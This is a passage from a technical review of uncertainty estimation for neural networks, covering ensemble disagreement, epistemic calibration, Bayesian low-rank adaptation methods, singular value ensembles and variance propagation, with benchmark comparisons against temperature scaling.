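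The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. When the simple networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to flag pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar, large networks trained on plenty of data did well. For large networks trained on little data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, which means they tended to disagree less on the house numbers than on familiar images. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, and Fellaji and Pennerath do not know why. On digits, disagreement stayed higher for unfamiliar pictures at every size they tried, though the difference shrank as the networks in the ensembles grew.

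They do not identify the cause of the hole. The training schedule may explain part of it. They used a fixed number of passes through the data, so networks trained on fewer images took fewer training steps. Networks that have barely moved from near-even class probabilities will agree with one another.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers a different explanation. Suppose someone divides a large set of trained networks into groups, averages the predictions within each group, and measures how much the averages disagree. If the predictions of single networks have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of 16 have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and the disagreement between groups approaches zero as the groups grow. The individual networks still disagree, but averaging hides the disagreement within each group. The total mutual information is the sum of the disagreement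 within groups and the disagreement between them.

Kirsch proposes that a very wide network behaves like a group of smaller networks. Its layers add up the outputs of many units, so differences among the units may cancel before they reach the prediction. Separately trained wide networks would then agree even if the units within each one vary a lot. Kirsch supports this by splitting larger networks into sub-models, which recovers some of the missing disagreement. The idea also resembles a theory of infinitely wide networks in which training leads every network to the same function, under certain conditions on the starting weights and learning rate. Those conditions matter because the starting weights had a permanent effect in Young's linear model. Kirsch calls the connection speculative and notes that other explanations may fit the experiments.

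The collapse in disagreement harmed detection less than the word "collapse" suggests. With 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, disagreement gradually became worse at detecting house numbers as the groups grew larger. With simple networks trained on digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, but the AUROC for recognising pictures of clothing improved slightly. Smaller scores can still rank inputs correctly, but a threshold chosen for one network's disagreement could accept almost every input if a team replaced that network with a wider one.

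### Calibrating the spread itself

If disagreement among the sampled networks can be too small, too large or irrelevant, a user needs a way to test it. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test for classifiers with two classes. It groups inputs by the whole set of the sampled networks' predictions, rather than by the average prediction as in ordinary calibration, and requires the average to match the observed class frequency in each group. A method that meets this requirement is epistemically calibrated.

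In the earlier example, three networks give the likelier class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 on one group of inputs, and all give it 0.86 on another. If the groups are the same size, ordinary calibration would allow that class to be correct on 76% of the first and 96% of the second, because those rates average 86%. Epistemic calibration requires 86% in both.

The condition has an equivalent form in terms of bias and variance. Let $r$ be the observed frequency of the positive class in a group, $\phi$ the probability from a randomly chosen network, and $\bar\phi$ the average. Then

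$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\phi)^2\big] = (r-\bar\phi)^2 + \text{Var}(\phi).$$

The networks' average squared error equals their variance only if $r=\bar\phi$. Epistemic calibration therefore means that the reported variance accounts for all of the networks' error relative to the group's frequency, with no bias.

Hoarau proves that under this condition, the spread contains no information about the label beyond the average prediction. So if an ensemble is epistemically calibrated, adding a disagreement score to the softmax confidence of its average can't improve how well it ranks errors. Disagreement can help only if the condition fails, as it does in the example with 76% and 96%. Hoarau's result is consistent with the many experiments in which disagreement ranked errors no better than confidence.

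The condition is weaker than it may sound, because $r$ is the frequency in a group, not the true probability for each input. Suppose that half of all cases are positive and every network predicts 50% for each. The networks are epistemically calibrated and show no epistemic uncertainty, although a better classifier might separate all the positive cases from the negative ones. Hoarau presents the result as complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, who define bias relative to each input's true probability.

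To measure departures from the condition, Hoarau sorts inputs into bins by all the networks' predictions and compares the two sides of the condition in each bin. The average difference is the expected epistemic calibration error. By the equation above, this error is roughly the square of the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points. The estimate approaches the true value with enough data, networks and bins. But the space of predictions has one dimension per network, so with ten networks most bins on a regular grid would be empty. Hoarau suggests clustering instead and reports satisfactory results with few bins.

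In Hoarau's tests, most Bayesian and ensemble methods did well on an artificial problem with two overlapping classes. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did worst, but its error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. Hoarau then compressed CIFAR-10 images into short codes and trained classifiers to separate each class from the other nine. Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, a similar method that switches off individual weights, did well on both ordinary and epistemic calibration. The random forest again did worst, and a Bayesian linear classifier did second worst. The linear classifier had been almost perfect on the artificial problem because the right boundary was a straight line.

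These tests used data from the training source, where the measure would reveal a shared mistake. If the networks all predicted 0.96 for a group of inputs and the observed frequency was 0.02, the squared error would be 0.88. The X-ray false alarms came from a different hospital system, so finding them with this measure would require labelled X-rays from that system.

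## Fine-tuned versions of large pre-trained models

Many classifiers now begin as a large network already trained on a huge general collection of images or text. A team then fine-tunes the network by continuing the training on its own, much smaller set of labelled examples.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to obtain networks that disagree. The members of a deep ensemble normally start from different random weights, but fine-tuned copies of one model all start from the same pre-trained weights. Seligmann and colleagues suspected this was why their ensembles of fine-tuned text classifiers brought almost no gain. Network size may also matter, since disagreement shrank in some experiments as the networks grew. Full copies also take a lot of memory. At 16 bits per weight, a language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so ten copies take up 140. Gillis and Trappenberg find that methods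 that train several full networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates but are also among the most resource-intensive.

Teams usually save memory by training only a small addition to the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, together called an adapter:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. The product $BA$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the pre-trained one.

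A posterior is also easier to approximate when fewer parameters are trained. Bayesian versions of LoRA keep $W_0$ fixed and approximate the posterior over the adapters alone, so each sampled network is the pre-trained model with slightly different adapters. Because the adapters are in many layers, the sampled networks can differ in their internal representation of an input, unlike samples from a last-layer method. But they all share the pre-trained weights, so their disagreement is unlikely to reveal a mistake that comes from those weights.

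### A posterior over the adapters

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to the adapters. A rank-8 adapter for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, still has about 6 million trainable weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 36 trillion entries. The method therefore simplifies the curvature and works in three steps:

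1. Fine-tune the adapters in the ordinary way, which gives weights $\hat\theta$ and raw scores $\hat z$ for each input.
2. Go through the training data once more to estimate the curvature $F$ separately for each layer, in a compressed form. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\lambda$ (one divided by its variance), the covariance of the weights is $\Sigma = (F+\lambda I)^{-1}$.
3. For a new input, treat the network as linear in its adapter weights near $\hat\theta$. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the raw scores with respect to those weights, the raw scores follow $\mathcal{N}(\hat z,\; J\Sigma J^\top)$.

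The method then samples raw scores instead of whole networks. If the raw scores of two classes differ by 2.2, the leading class gets a probability of 90%. If that difference has a variance of 4, averaging over the samples lowers the probability to about 80%.

Variational versions learn the spread of the weights during training. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) gives every entry of $A$ a mean and a standard deviation and leaves $B$ fixed at prediction time. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScalaBL, which places a vector $s$ with one entry per rank between the two matrices, so that $W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$. Only $s$ is random, which adds about 1,000 parameters to an entire language model.

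IVON-LoRA, from Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, replaces the usual optimiser with IVON, which learns a Gaussian for every entry of both matrices. IVON already estimates each weight's curvature $h$, so the variance needs almost no extra computation:

$$v = \frac{1}{N(h+\delta)}$$

Here $N$ is the effective number of training examples and $\delta$ is the weight decay. After training, the method sets the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variance to zero.

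Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) adds Gaussian noise to an already trained adapter, searching for the largest noise level that barely worsens the fit to the training data. The table compares the resources needed for one layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at rank 8.

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra values to store | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | one more pass through the data | compressed curvature | 1, plus derivatives |
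| BLoB | some at every step | 32,768 | usually 10 |
| IVON-LoRA | almost none | 65,536 | 10, or 1 with the means alone |
| ScalaBL | some at every step | 16 | usually 10 |
| TFB | a search for one noise level | 1 for the whole network | usually 10 |
| Ten separate adapters | nine more trainings | 589,824 | 10 |

Other variants change which part is random. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch off whole ranks of the adapter in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a posterior from Gaussian processes in *Bayesian-LoRA*, which adds about 420,000 parameters and takes 1.2 times as much computation to train.

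### Calibration against a tuned temperature

Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, on six sets of questions with fixed answer choices. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
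| IVON-LoRA, means only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, 10 samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

BLoB was the best calibrated method, and IVON-LoRA was the most accurate. More than half of IVON-LoRA's improvement in expected calibration error came from using its mean weights, without any sampling. But the ordinary adapter was badly overconfident, and Cong and colleagues did not try temperature scaling, the simplest remedy.

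Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) included a temperature-scaled adapter among the nine methods they benchmarked in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Several of them had also proposed ScalaBL. The benchmark uses Qwen3 models, some text-only and some that also accept images. The table shows two tasks, each with two possible answers and an 8-billion-weight model. In one, the model answers yes-or-no questions about radiology images after training on 1,681 examples. In the other, it fills a gap in a sentence after training on 640.

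| Method | Radiology: accuracy | Radiology: ECE | Radiology: NLL | Sentences: accuracy | Sentences: ECE | Sentences: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 89.2% | 0.100 | 0.98 | 76.0% | 0.227 | 2.61 |
| The same, with a temperature | 89.2% | 0.032 | 0.27 | 76.0% | 0.126 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 89.3% | 0.082 | 0.72 | 76.0% | 0.198 | 1.80 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 89.1% | 0.109 | 0.32 | 76.0% | 0.189 | 0.61 |
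| BLoB | 88.6% | 0.049 | 0.28 | 77.1% | 0.108 | 0.61 |
| ScalaBL | 87.7% | 0.037 | 0.27 | 76.1% | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| TFB | 88.5% | 0.081 | 0.58 | 76.1% | 0.199 | 1.87 |

Fitting a single number, the temperature, improved calibration about as much as the best Bayesian methods and far more than the ensemble of adapters did. On the sentence task, though, Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled validation sentences, 47 times as many as they used for training, and a team with that many labels would train on them. When the researchers varied the training set from 160 to 10,234 sentences, the Bayesian methods beat the ordinary adapter on the small sets, but the differences largely disappeared on the largest one.

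Fitting a temperature requires labelled data, and with very few labels it can make a model's probabilities worse. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on three sentiment tasks and one news-topic task with 64 to 4,096 examples. With 64 examples, only 13 were left for validation, and fitting a temperature on them worsened NLL and ECE for every method.

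Their own method sets the prior precision $\lambda$ for Laplace-LoRA without validation data. It runs the pre-trained model on the training examples and compares its errors across pairs of examples. Two examples are related if the same small change in the weights would move both predictions in the same direction. The more the errors on related examples agree, the larger the weight change needed to fit the data, and the wider the prior should be. This takes at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning. Its NLL was better than the ordinary adapter's in all 46 runs. Choosing $\lambda$ on validation data improved NLL by a further 0.03 to 0.09, but adding a temperature to the new method reduced that gap to at most 0.01 with at least 256 examples.

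These calibration results are weak evidence of how well the methods flag individual errors. With two classes, Bayesian averaging can improve the ranking of predictions by confidence, but temperature scaling cannot. The sentence task suggests slightly that averaging did so, since BLoB's Brier score was 0.341 and the temperature-scaled adapter's was 0.366, though part of that difference comes from BLoB's higher accuracy.

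### Singular value ensembles

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, train even fewer weights per member. Any weight matrix can be written as

$$W = U\,\Sigma\,V^\top,$$

where $V^\top$ splits the input into perpendicular directions, the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ stretches each direction by a number called its singular value, and $U$ turns the results into output directions. Turkoglu and colleagues assume that pre-training has already found useful directions, so they freeze $U$ and $V$. Each member gets its own copy of the singular values, its own biases (the constants that a layer adds) and its own output layer. They change the starting values by a random 1% or so, train all the members together and average their predictions.

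A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 4,096 singular values, a sixteenth of the number of parameters in a rank-8 adapter. For an ensemble of eight members built on BERT-base, a small language model, the method added 1% to the parameters, compared with 10% for eight adapters and 700% for eight full copies. Prediction still takes one pass per member. On the same model, all eight members together took 22 milliseconds per input, while Laplace-LoRA took 313 milliseconds.

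Without the initial random changes, the members stayed identical and mutual information was zero. With changes of 10%, mutual information rose well above its usual level, but accuracy on a flower-recognition task fell from 95% to 76%. Larger changes can therefore increase disagreement by making the members worse.

The table shows accuracy and ECE on four image collections. Each ensemble has four members, and the singular-values-only column shows results for a single network with only its singular values fine-tuned.

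| Images | One network, ordinary fine-tuning | One network, singular values only | Deep ensemble | Singular value ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 86.3%, 0.039 | 91.8%, 0.018 | 91.5%, 0.009 | 95.4%, 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1%, 0.062 | 82.6%, 0.011 | 85.4%, 0.039 | 85.6%, 0.021 |
| Textures | 60.2%, 0.116 | 78.4%, 0.082 | 65.4%, 0.076 | 79.5%, 0.063 |
| Pets | 81.4%, 0.086 | 87.2%, 0.019 | 89.2%, 0.133 | 90.1%, 0.022 |

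The singular value ensemble was more accurate than the deep ensemble on all four datasets, but a single network fine-tuned the same way had much of the benefit, and on CIFAR-100 and the pets its ECE was lower than the ensemble's. The comparison with the deep ensemble therefore partly reflects the difference between two ways of fine-tuning.

With Llama 2 on science questions, a singular value ensemble of 16 members had an ECE of 0.038, BLoB had 0.036, and a deep ensemble of only three members had 0.099. With four members, the singular value ensemble's ECE was 0.058. Turkoglu and colleagues did not report results for a temperature-scaled version of the ordinary network on any of these tasks.

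They also checked, in a single run, how well the scores catch errors on familiar CIFAR-100 images. Softmax confidence was the better score for both ensembles, with an AURC of 0.028 for each. With mutual information, the AURC was 0.034 for the deep ensemble and 0.035 for the singular value ensemble.

### Passing variances through the network

Sampling ten networks takes ten passes for every input. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) replace these with one longer pass, in which every unit has a mean and a variance instead of a single value. They apply this method, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), to networks trained with IVON, which gives each weight a mean and a variance.

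For one weight $w$ multiplied by an independent input $x$, the product has mean $\mu_w\mu_x$ and variance

$$(\sigma_w^2+\mu_w^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mu_x^2 .$$

If the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25 and the input is exactly 3, the output has mean 6 and variance 2.25. Multiplying by a second weight with the same mean and variance gives a mean of 12 and a variance of about 18.6, so uncertainty builds up from layer to layer.

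The next step is the activation function. Suppose a ReLU receives a value with mean −1 and variance 1. The mean network, which sets every weight to its mean, would output 0. But some sampled networks would have a positive value there, so the average output is 0.083. CVP computes this average exactly. An earlier method for large models approximates the ReLU by a straight line and gets 0, so its means match the mean network's values all the way to the last layer.

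Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which divide a layer's values by their spread. CVP divides by the expected spread, which is larger when the values are uncertain, so uncertain signals shrink more. After the last layer, CVP samples the raw scores and averages their softmax probabilities, which takes very little time.

These rules treat the units as independent, which they are not, and the resulting error grows with depth. CVP corrects for this by rescaling the variances inside the network with a few factors fitted on labelled held-out data. A prediction takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass and uses about twice the memory.

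The table shows selective prediction for four fine-tuned models. One classifies CIFAR-100 images, one judges whether a statement about two photographs is true, and two, BEiT-3 and ViLT, answer questions about photographs. Coverage is the largest share of inputs that a system can answer with an error rate of at most 1%.

| Task | AURC: mean network | AURC: 4 samples | AURC: CVP | Coverage: mean network | Coverage: 4 samples | Coverage: CVP |
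|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0242 | 0.0232 | 0.0216 | 52.8% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Statements | 0.0561 | 0.0555 | 0.0524 | 17.1% | 21.8% | 23.5% |
| Questions, BEiT-3 | 0.0767 | 0.0776 | 0.0757 | 22.1% | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| Questions, ViLT | 0.1053 | 0.1087 | 0.1030 | 13.3% | 15.7% | 17.4% |

CVP had the best result in every row. Wieczorek and colleagues also scaled the mean network's raw scores with a fitted temperature, which left the AURC unchanged on the last three tasks and made it slightly worse on CIFAR-100. In this comparison, a Bayesian method beat a tuned softmax baseline at selective prediction.

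On CIFAR-100, CVP's gain came mostly from making fewer errors. It raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.1%, while its relative AURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is chance, fell only from about 0.131 to 0.127. ViLT's accuracy hardly changed, so its gain came from better ranking.

Four samples is also a small number. IVON-LoRA and BLoB averaged over ten, and the table does not show whether CVP would beat a larger sample. The coverage figures assume the best threshold for the test data, which a user would not know in advance. Wieczorek and colleagues tested only familiar inputs and left out-of-distribution detection to future work.

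### Shifted and unfamiliar inputs

Samplawski and colleagues tested fine-tuned models under distribution shift and kept the temperature-scaled adapter in the comparison. In one experiment they added noise to the radiology images, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a 0–255 scale, and every method lost accuracy. At the strongest noise, the ordinary adapter still had low average entropy on the images it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy on theirs. The temperature-scaled adapter was competitive with them. The comparison did not include entropy on correct answers, so it does not show whether any method ranked its errors as more uncertain than its correct answers.

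In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on elementary science questions and tested them on exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. The smallest model's accuracy fell from about 70% to about 40%. The table gives this model's ECE, and the figure for the exam questions is an average over the five subjects.

| Method | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, new subjects |
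|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| The same, with a temperature | 0.056 | 0.142 |
| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 0.175 | 0.260 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.122 | 0.222 |
| BLoB | 0.052 | 0.137 |
| ScalaBL | 0.046 | 0.148 |
| TFB | 0.110 | 0.212 |

The temperature no longer suited the data once the subjects changed, as in earlier experiments with corrupted images. But the calibration of BLoB and ScalaBL deteriorated just as much, so neither gained a clear advantage from its posterior.

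Kuśmierczyk and colleagues used mutual information to separate film and product reviews from news articles. Their version of Laplace-LoRA had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 when the unfamiliar texts were news articles and 0.83 to 0.90 when they were reviews. They excluded the ordinary fine-tuned model because it has no posterior, but it does have a softmax confidence, and without that baseline the test cannot show that the posterior helped.

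Turkoglu and colleagues included ordinary networks when they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. With softmax confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.766 for a single network, 0.792 for a deep ensemble, 0.816 for a singular value ensemble and 0.828 for an ensemble of adapters.

In the single run mentioned above, Turkoglu and colleagues also compared mutual information with the entropy of the averaged prediction. Mutual information was slightly better for the deep ensemble (0.825 against 0.819) but worse for the singular value ensemble (0.827 against 0.839). They conclude that mutual information is the more informative score for unfamiliar inputs, but their numbers support this only for the deep ensemble, where the difference is too small to establish from one run.

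For both ensembles, mutual information was about three times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. However, the deep ensemble averaged 0.110 nats on familiar images, while the singular value ensemble averaged 0.007 on familiar images and 0.026 on unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.11 would therefore defer many familiar images with the deep ensemble and almost no unfamiliar images with the singular value ensemble.
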